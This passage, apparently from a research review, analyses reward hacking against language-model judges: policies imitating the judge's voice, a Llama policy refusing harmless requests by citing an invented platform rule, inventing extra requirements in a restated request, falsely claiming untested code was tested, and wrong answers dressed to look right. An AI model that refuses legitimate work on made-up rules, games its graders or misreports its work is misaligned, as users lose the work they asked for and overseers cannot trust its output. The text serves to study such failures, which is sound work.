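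The high frequency of the imitation can't replace that test. Once almost every answer, right or wrong, contains the imitation, few answers without it are left for comparison. GRPO would also stop reinforcing a feature that all answers share, though the algorithm used here is proprietary and may work differently. The reward still kept rising while accuracy fell. Longer or more persuasive imitation might explain the later gains in reward, but so might the shortcuts and the confident tone.

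A judge's approval can also rise sharply without imitation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers it accepted after training were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than those it had accepted before.

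After this training, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing answers, it accepted 1%. Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer anchors a judge that hasn't yet committed to its own.

The same thing may have happened at DeepMind. A judge that used to write 3,000 words and now writes 500 is probably working out fewer answers for itself, which would leave it open to any plausible mistake. The solver's imitation of the judge could have caused this or just appeared at the same time. The debate runs don't settle which. In those runs, the solver didn't imitate the judge and the judge stayed reliable for longer, but the judge was also reading a critique, which could explain the difference.

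Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking debate prevents, or how these appear in individual solutions. They also can't explain why hacking starts when it does relative to the improvement in mathematics. Two experiments that need fairly little compute would help establish the role of the imitation. One would delete the voices of Bob and the judge from late answers and count the votes again, and the other would add the same passages to early answers that lack them. A third experiment, which needs more compute, would repeat the training with no reward for any answer that mentions the judge or Bob. If accuracy still peaked and declined, the imitation would not be necessary for the hacking.

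## Refusals defended with invented rules and self-assessment

The DeepMind policy surrounded its solutions with imitated verdicts, but it still attempted the problems. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale University described a policy that had learned to refuse ordinary requests and justify the refusals with a rule it had made up. The training judge rewarded these refusals, and so did the stronger judge that the researchers were using to check for reward hacking.

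### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

The researchers wanted to know whether judges that reason in writing before scoring are safer to train against than judges that score immediately. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and treated its scores, which ran from 0 to 9, as correct. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores.

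The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to copy the reference judge's written reasoning from about 164,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for agreeing with that judge's scores.

Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and the reference judge both scored the policies' answers to separate test requests. If the training judge's scores rose while the reference judge's fell, the policy was hacking.

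### Opposite results under the reference judge

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them. The reference judge's scores rose at first and then dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the drop. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

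The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned nearly the maximum reward, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too. These scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The researchers suggest that the policies had by then explored enough to find an effective strategy.

The judges' accuracy before policy training did little to predict this difference. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet policies trained against the reasoning judge did better with the reference judge. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, trained by reinforcement learning without first copying the reference judge's reasoning, scored 85.1. Policies trained against that judge scored well with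 it but not with the reference judge.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Policies trained against the 43-token version hacked their judge more severely than those trained against the 200-token version, and the reference judge gave its highest scores to policies trained against the 982-token version. A small judge could lose the benefit of reasoning, since policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still eventually got worse.

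Before the researchers read the answers, a reasonably large judge that had learned to reason like the reference judge seemed, from the scores alone, to have solved the problem.

### The parts of the defence

One test request asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 training steps against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy refused, citing a platform rule, and offered help with research or study tips instead. It then signalled that its answer was over but kept writing. It assessed the refusal as correct, set out an invented rule forbidding essays and advice about habits, and repeated that the request broke this rule and the refusal was right. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

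Only the refusal is addressed to the user, who gets it instead of the requested work. The invented rule is the basis of the argument for refusing. If the platform forbids essays and the user asks for one, declining is correct. This reasoning is valid, but the platform has no such rule. The argument also rebuts in advance the obvious objection that the response doesn't do what the user asked.

Without adding any argument, the false ending can make the text after it look like part of the grading prompt, which placed each answer between a line marking its start and a line marking its end. The assessment then reads like an evaluator's comment, and the rule reads like an instruction from whoever runs the platform. The assessment is an ordinary compliance claim, like those the science policies made about their rubrics, but written as if by another speaker.

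The DeepMind policy also wrote in other voices, but it used characters its instructions had mentioned and put their lines in the middle of its solution. The Llama policy's imitation is more useful because a judge might discount a writer's opinion of its own work but still follow a rule that seems to come from the operator.

The strategy also requires very little knowledge. The model can invent a rule against whatever the user asked for, so the same few steps work for an essay, a recipe or a piece of code. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this may be much easier to learn than writing each of those things well.

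The researchers don't say whether the policy represented the rule as false. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined a similar question about a model that began to fabricate claims when trained to persuade another model. The paper attributes the fabrications both to hallucination and to deception, where the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support a claim. The Llama policy doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, so there is less to examine.

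### How the reference judge reasoned

The reference judge gave the refusal a 9. Its reasoning notes that the user asked for 350 words, then states as fact that the policy disallows such an essay, and concludes that the refusal was correct, gave a clear reason and offered alternatives. Those last points closely match the policy model's self-assessment.

The researchers had instructed the judge to put faithful execution of the user's request first, to check whether the answer was "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score", and to treat any such answer as very poor. They had based these warnings on tricks they saw in preliminary runs. The judge considered whether the answer was adversarial, but wrote that it contained no adversarial content. Several further revisions of the prompt also failed.

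Unlike the DeepMind judge's reply, this reasoning explicitly relies on what the policy made up, so it is more direct evidence that the invented rule affected the score. A better test would be to remove the rule, the false ending and the self-assessment one at a time and grade the answers again. The researchers don't report doing this, so we don't know how much each part contributed or whether a simpler version would have worked as well.

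### Why a refusal could earn a high score

Model judges choose refusals more often than people do, but not often enough to make refusal a good strategy by itself. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' choices between pairs of chatbot answers with the choices of two model judges on the same pairs. Users preferred an answer that refused on ethical grounds in 8% of its comparisons, GPT-4o in 31%, and Llama 3 70B in 27%. Both judges still rejected such refusals far more often than they chose them, and ordinary answers won 46% and 50% of the time.

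*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined potentially harmful requests on which human annotators had disagreed. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When both answers refused, the judge strongly favoured refusals that proposed a solution, and those that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 71% of the time. The Llama policy's offer of study tips may have helped it for the same reason. Still, if a judge usually prefers compliance even with a questionable request, a bare refusal to write about good habits should have scored badly, so the policy probably needed to convince the judge that the request wasn't allowed.

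The reference judge may have been unusually likely to accept that claim. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained both models to follow its safety policies and to refuse a wide range of content. This training gives a model reason to check whether a rule forbids a request, and the model may readily accept a rule that appears to settle the question. In one informal test, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied a rule itself. It was instructed to care only about self-preservation, and when a user asked how to delete its files, it cited a policy against wrongdoing in its reasoning and refused. Without that instruction, it explained how to delete them.

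The smaller reasoning judges learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, so they could have picked up its habit of consulting rules. This would help explain why policies trained against judges without that preparation scored poorly with the reference judge. The researchers don't test this explanation, however, and copying the reasoning must have taught the smaller judges many other things, including some real skill at grading.

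The wording of even a genuine rule can affect a judge's verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that judged whether an AI agent had acted safely when it retrieved and paraphrased public health information. The model called the actions safe under two wordings of a safety policy but unsafe under a third, which had the same content but put an exception about authorisation first. The researchers wrote those rules, whereas the Llama policy could choose its own. Fake references are another form of false authority, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which they swayed both human judges and language models.

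OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models to rank messages by source, so that the system's instructions override the developer's, and the developer's override the user's. This gave the models some protection against text that is disguised as an instruction, but OpenAI reports that it works less well than in its o4-mini model. In a test where the user tries to make the model say a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-120b passed 78.0% of the time and o4-mini passed 91.7%.

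This protection was less relevant because the grading prompt put the scoring rules, the user's request and the policy's answer into a single message, which gave all three the same rank. The judge had to infer from the text where the answer ended, and the policy had learned to blur that boundary.

### Success with a judge that took no part in training

The researchers also tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the chatbot benchmark on which the policy trained with Rubric-ARM had gained points. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative-writing requests, and with one from o3-mini for 500 difficult requests in areas such as programming and mathematics. The table gives scores as percentages, adjusted for style. The first Llama policy is the one that wrote the refusals, and the second comes from a later run with a judge that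 compared pairs of answers.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge scoring single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge comparing pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

In creative writing, the policy that wrote the refusals scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Its score of 39.1 on hard prompts is slightly higher than that of Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. The benchmark's results don't include the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, so the exact gain from training is unknown. A comparison with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger relative, gives some idea of how unlikely these scores would be for an honest model of this size.

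Part of the gap between the policy's two scores may come from the judge's instructions. The judge, GPT-4.1, had to write its own answer before comparing the other two for hard prompts, but not for creative writing. A similar requirement made the judge in Zhou's experiment much harder to fool. But the two halves of the benchmark also differ in their requests and opponents, and the policy trained on pairs did very well on both halves.

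The other two starting models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, also earned rising scores from the reference judge when trained against reasoning judges, but they scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2 than Llama-3.1-8B did. The researchers attribute this to differences between the starting models and don't investigate further. All of the striking evidence of transfer to GPT-4.1 therefore comes from two Llama-3.1-8B runs.

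### Changing the question to suit the answer

In the second run, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared the policy's answers with one another. The reward for an answer $y_i$ in a group of $G$ was the share of the other answers that it beat:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,\right]$$

Because every win for one answer is a loss for another, the average reward in a group is always one half if the judge is consistent, and a developer watching it would see neither progress nor hacking. The researchers tracked the policy by comparing its answers with GPT-4o's. Training took roughly six times as long as with single scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

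Under this reward, an answer can score higher by making the competing answers look worse as well as by looking better itself. The Llama policy learned to do both. It still wrote false endings, now in great numbers, and repeatedly praised itself. In the published example, it answers the request rather than refusing, then restates the request with extra requirements that its answer already meets.

In this example, the user asked for a Python script that saves an image from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script and then presented a longer version of the request, which required two specific headings, a specific last word and exactly the code the policy had just written. No other answer could have met these requirements, because nobody else had seen them.

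GPT-4.1 treated the demands as if the user had made them. Its own answer followed the invented format and reused the policy's code. It then criticised o3-mini's script, which came with explanations and instructions for use, for lacking the headings and the final word, and judged the policy's answer significantly better. Writing its own answer first didn't prevent this mistake, because it had already accepted the altered question.

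It also called the policy's answer "exactly correct". The script in that answer calls a screenshot function that MoviePy, the video library it uses, doesn't have, so it would stop with an error before saving any images. The policy had nevertheless reported that the script was tested on a Mac. That test never happened, and running the code would have exposed the false compliance claim.

Adjusting for style reduced this policy's advantage but left most of it. Without the adjustment, the policy scored 99.2% in creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, higher than any other model in the comparison.

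### When the reference check is fooled too

Comparing the two judges' scores correctly exposed the policies trained against non-reasoning judges, but it also cleared a policy that refused to do its work. The formula that splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise shows how this can happen. Subtracting the reference judge's score from the training judge's gives

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{ref}} = (B_{\text{train}} - B_{\text{ref}}) + (\epsilon_{\text{train}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

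The gap between the two judges' scores measures only how their biases and noise differ, because the answer's true quality cancels out. If an invented rule raises both scores by four points, the gap stays the same, however bad the answer is.

The two judges came from different model families, but they were also not fully independent, because the training judge had learned to reproduce the reference judge's scores and reasoning. A policy that learns to exploit weaknesses in the training judge may well be exploiting weaknesses that the reference judge shares. If so, closer agreement between the judges makes training more efficient at producing responses that fool both.

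GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so its verdicts are better evidence that the weakness is widespread. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and the two may share data or training methods. The benchmark's developers also offer Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce, and they report no scores from another company's judge. Other experiments, however, have found that judges from different model families share some errors.

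Agreement with people on ordinary answers also offers limited reassurance. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which introduced Arena-Hard, describes checking the benchmark against human preferences. That check is informative about models whose developers were trying to please users. It would rarely include the kind of answers a policy gives after a thousand steps of training to score well with a judge, and people and judges are most likely to disagree about those answers. The Meta and Yale researchers don't report human ratings of their policies' answers, but few users would probably choose a refusal to discuss good habits over an essay about them.

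A simple count of refusals would have revealed the problem, since few people would expect a chatbot to refuse a large share of harmless requests, and the count doesn't depend on whether a judge finds the refusals justified. For the screenshot script, running the code would have been enough. The researchers discovered the strategy by reading a sample of answers, which takes little effort compared with 1,200 steps of training. This worked in this case because the failure was obvious to anyone who knew what the user had asked for.

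## High scores won without addressing the grader

The invented rule and the imitated verdicts in those runs were statements about how the judge should grade the answer. Other policies have won inflated scores without such statements. Some wrote almost nothing, some changed the layout, and some made mistakes that looked like ordinary good work. A high score for a bad answer therefore does not by itself show that a policy has learned to argue with its grader.

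### Empty openers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and only had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained only the opening words of a solution, such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", but the judge consistently accepted them.

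To see how widespread the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges with ten minimal responses on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" in several languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a mistake. The table shows the average acceptance rate and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest rate |
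|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because it would have used normal answers, which don't stop after two words. On those answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

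The judge did much better on mathematics without the question, which is a clue to the cause. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the response and the correct answer, its average acceptance rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees a question and the start of a solution completes the solution itself, then accepts the response because its own result matches the correct answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

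An opener such as "Thought process:" raises the score without helping with the task, so it fits the broad definition of grader-directed text, but it isn't an argument because it makes no claim that a judge could believe or reject. On the school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 89.0% of the time and "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time, so the words hardly mattered. They mattered more on competition problems, where it accepted the blank space 17.9% of the time and the phrase 82.3% of the time, but even there the phrase contains no reason to accept an answer. The policy also had little to discover, because many solutions start with a phrase like this and it only had to stop early.

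### Headings, bullet points and invented context

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports an accident in one of 16 training runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures. In that run, Su trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o judged the model's answers and was given the correct ones for comparison. Su also tracked the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. After about 400 steps, the share of SimpleQA answers that the judge marked correct jumped from around 5% to around 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal.

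On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers. Su doesn't explain why this is so much lower than the peak of the training curve. It is still far too high, since only 6.7% of the answers contained the correct answer or its main words, slightly down from 8.0% before training. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of answers, while 16.0% contained the correct one. Word matching can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the judge accepted fewer of the untrained model's answers than word matching did. The judge was also fairly consistent, accepting between 32.0% and 34.0% of the same SimpleQA answers across five gradings.

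The most obvious change was in how the answers looked. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. They were also longer and had more bold text and bullet points. And 55% contained a "key context" section, which Su describes as fabricated.

Su tested whether layout alone could raise scores by running something like the deletion test in reverse. GPT-4o was told to add headings, bullets and other structure to existing answers while leaving the underlying answer unchanged, and the same judge graded the results. Su then repeated the test with GPT-5 as the rewriter.

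| Training and question set | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics only, SimpleQA | 3.3% | 14.7% | not reported |
| Mixed rewards, SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
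| HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o's rewriting raised the scores of the normally behaved models by 7 to 13 points, and GPT-5's by 12 to 17. Su concludes that the judge gives higher scores to structured answers, and that the policy trained only on HotpotQA gained little from rewriting because it had already learned the style the judge scores highest. Three of that policy's four results fit this account, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, about as much as the other models' scores.

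A more serious weakness of the test is that GPT-4o and GPT-5 know many facts that a 4-billion-parameter model doesn't, and either could have added a correct one while rewriting an answer. Su doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the correct answer, so the larger increases with GPT-5 could reflect better layout or more knowledge. Asking the same models to rewrite the answers as plain paragraphs would have separated the two. Even if the increases came entirely from layout, rewriting raised the untrained model's score on SimpleQA to only about 20%, well short of the policy's 31.3%. The policy had therefore probably learned something besides layout, and inventing context is an obvious candidate.

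Other experiments suggest that a policy can learn a rewarded form on one set of questions and use it on another. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used the same SimpleQA grading instructions as a training reward, warns that weaker judges may accept wrong answers if they are long enough, though it gives no figures. Longer answers can also be more accurate. In the *Blind Spots* experiments, training with one judge led a Llama model to answer in full sentences, which doubled the length of its answers and corrected a third of its earlier mistakes.

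Headings and bullets may mislead a grader by making an answer look careful, but they contain no claims, so they aren't arguments. The "key context" sections are harder to classify because a made-up fact is a reason to believe the answer, even though it is false.

### Wrong answers that look right

In Zhou's experiment, a model judged its own answers and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 with no visible trick, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Zhou measured accuracy by exact comparison with the correct final answer, a check that neither the policy nor the judge ever sees. Zhou calls this method a hidden-anchor audit, where the anchor is the hidden check.

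A short formula shows where the increase came from:

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Here $p$ is the pass rate, $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is its false-positive rate. Accuracy didn't change, and the judge already accepted nearly all the right answers. But $f$ rose from 0.65 to 0.91 in the run that Zhou reports in most detail, so the judge caught fewer of the policy's mistakes.

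The formula also implies that the gap between pass rate and accuracy $a$ can't exceed $1-a$. With the model's reasoning suppressed, $a$ was about 0.20, so the gap could be as large as 0.80, and it was 0.74. In a test where the model could reason, it got 84% of problems right and the gap was only 0.09. The headline result therefore describes a policy working well below its ability, and is best read as a warning about tasks that a policy mostly gets wrong.

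The policy's wrong answers also became more convincing to models other than its own judge. Zhou showed the same answers to a panel of three models from different developers (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. That was the mildest result of three runs, which averaged 65% after training. For 117 of the 255 questions on which the panel newly approved a wrong answer, no member had approved the policy's earlier attempt.

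A control experiment links the effect to the judge's reward. Zhou repeated the training with exact correctness as the reward and kept everything else the same. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three points. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, scores inflated in only three of five runs. In those three, the answers also grew longer, whereas the wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted had become shorter.

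*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* includes an example in which a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. In another pairing from the same study, the share of answers to unseen problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

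These solutions contain nothing aimed at the judge. There is no boast to delete, and the wrong sum is part of the attempt to solve the problem. The experiments may have left little room for anything else, since Zhou's policy had to reply in a fixed format with a final answer and a trace of its working. But the GRPO policies had no such format, and in the one pairing where *Who Sets the Pace* describes a search for tricks with particular words or symbols, it found none. (That judge did accept 97% of the wrong answers that broke off at the length limit, an echo of the empty openers.)

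It is less clear what such a policy has learned. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that on factual questions, rewarded mistakes mostly did not carry over to other questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Yet Zhou's policy fooled judges on problems it had never seen. This may be because a wrong capital city is useful for only one question, while tidy working that hides a slip can appear in the answer to almost any arithmetic problem. If so, the policies in the mathematics experiments learned a way of presenting solutions, which makes them more like the layout case than they first appear.

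### Facts that the rubric counts

A judge with a rubric can inflate a score in two ways. It can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both while training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions.

For the first, they took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models on their reference panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so by the end most of the apparent new progress was false. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

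The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when it wasn't. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific point. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for the weak and the strong judge. If the policy had discovered one powerful trick, such as claiming that it had met every criterion, one kind of error might have become dominant. The categories can't rule out such claims, though, because they describe the judge's mistakes and not the policy's wording.

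A policy that gets a high score for a partial answer or a near miss hasn't argued with the grader. If it names two of three required symptoms, for example, it has done part of the task, and the grader has miscounted.

The second problem remained even when the judge was good. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with those from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

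The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check whether statements are true or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be bloated or wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. The judges that preferred the untrained model were also language models, so a doctor or patient might choose differently.

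In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what someone would say next in an everyday conversation. A judge compared each prediction with the person's real reply and scored it for similar meaning and for including all the relevant information. The scores rose throughout training, but the model's replies became long and over-accommodating, full of needless affirmations and side details. Two annotators compared model replies with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time, and never preferred a reply from a model trained on the judge's scores.

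The model also got worse at predicting real replies. The average log-probability it gave them fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 in a version that reasoned before replying. The human comparisons are hard to dismiss, but this second measure is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's output on fewer phrasings, which lowers the probability of others that are just as good.

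In these conversations, the policy addressed affirmations such as "of course, I understand completely" to the other speaker, though they might look like flattery of the grader. The judge scored how much of the real reply's content the policy's prediction covered, and a prediction that says a bit of everything is more likely to cover that content. As with the medical answers, the policy produced more of what the criteria measured, while its replies got worse in ways the criteria missed.

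### Human raters and arguments for wrong answers

People can also accept a model's wrong answers more readily after the model is trained. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes a policy better at its task or only makes it seem better.

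Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. They trained one policy with a reward model fitted to ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general preferences from a public chatbot site. In the other task, the policy wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing a problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the student evaluators, who in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

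Wen and colleagues then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes each to assess an answer with the text in front of them, and 10 students ten minutes to assess a program, which they could run. The evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the trained policies' work than of the untrained policies', although correctness had barely changed. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The evaluators weren't slacking, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

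On the reading test, both trained and untrained policies made up evidence, but the trained ones did so more convincingly. One answer about academic publishing included invented statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained policies also quoted the text selectively and were less likely to contradict themselves halfway through. Their programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made errors harder to spot by reading. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

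A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, makes these results look much less typical of RLHF. The texts in the reading test average about 5,000 tokens, but the published code cut them to roughly a tenth of that before passing them to the policy. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the text, so they couldn't check the answers against it. With the policy usually unable to work out the right answer either, a convincing argument was almost the only thing left to reward. In the paper's reproduction, the trained policy chose the same option about 98% of the time (A in some runs, B in others).

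Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training for the general reward model with the full text, a newer Llama model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with no improvement in the original set-up. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as it had in their reproduction of the original. They treat a fall in accuracy as the sign of reward hacking and attribute it entirely to the missing information. That conflicts with this last run, in which the information was still missing but accuracy didn't fall. The run probably still counts as hacking under the broader definition, in which reward rises without a rise in quality. Their results do show that giving both models the text made a very large difference to accuracy.

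They didn't repeat the human study, the experiments with the specialised reward model or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment had cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy towards dense code.

The original team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software commonly shortens its inputs, and that hiding the text from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is somewhat persuasive for RLAIF, where judges often lack the correct answer. But their human evaluators did have the text, and even in three minutes a reader can look up a quotation, which a reward model without the text can't do. The human false-positive rates are still real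 measurements of what those policies wrote. They show what can happen when a policy trains on a reward model that can't check facts, but they are much weaker evidence about RLHF with adequate information.

### Persuasive content and grader-directed text

The programs in that study passed the tests that evaluators tended to write, which misled the evaluators but clearly involved no argument. The reading test is a borderline case because the policy argued at length for conclusions that were often wrong, and evaluators believed it.

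The argument Wen and colleagues asked for makes claims about the text, whereas a compliance claim describes the response itself. If "The author says that journals would earn more" is false, it misleads a student doing homework as well as a grader. "This response meets all the criteria" tells a reader nothing about journals, even if it is true. Because the argument was a required part of the answer, deleting it and grading again would only show that an incomplete answer scores lower.

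Compliance claims and arguments need different checks. A judge that looks for the content itself can ignore every compliance claim without losing anything. But it has to consider arguments, because the task calls for a good argument for a right answer. Consistency, relevant quotations and a lack of obvious gaps make such an argument good, and they also make an argument for a wrong answer convincing. The judge can tell the two apart only by checking the answer or its evidence, for example by searching the text for a quotation that might be invented.

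Invented evidence is the most borderline case. A policy that makes up statistics because doing so raised its reward has learned a way to win approval, even though every sentence is about the subject. A policy that misreads a passage and sincerely argues for the wrong option has only made a mistake, but it may produce the same text, so readers can't tell the two apart from the text or the score. Comparing how often quotations are false before and after training would be more informative. Wen and colleagues report that fabrication was already common before training and became more convincing, but they give no counts.

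Many answers combine persuasive content with text directed at the grader. In the DeepMind policy's solution to the letters problem, the faulty count of typing orders is persuasive content, and the critic's approving review is directed at the grader. The judge accepted the whole answer, but it might have accepted a plausible wrong count without the review.

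## What decides which weakness of a judge a policy finds

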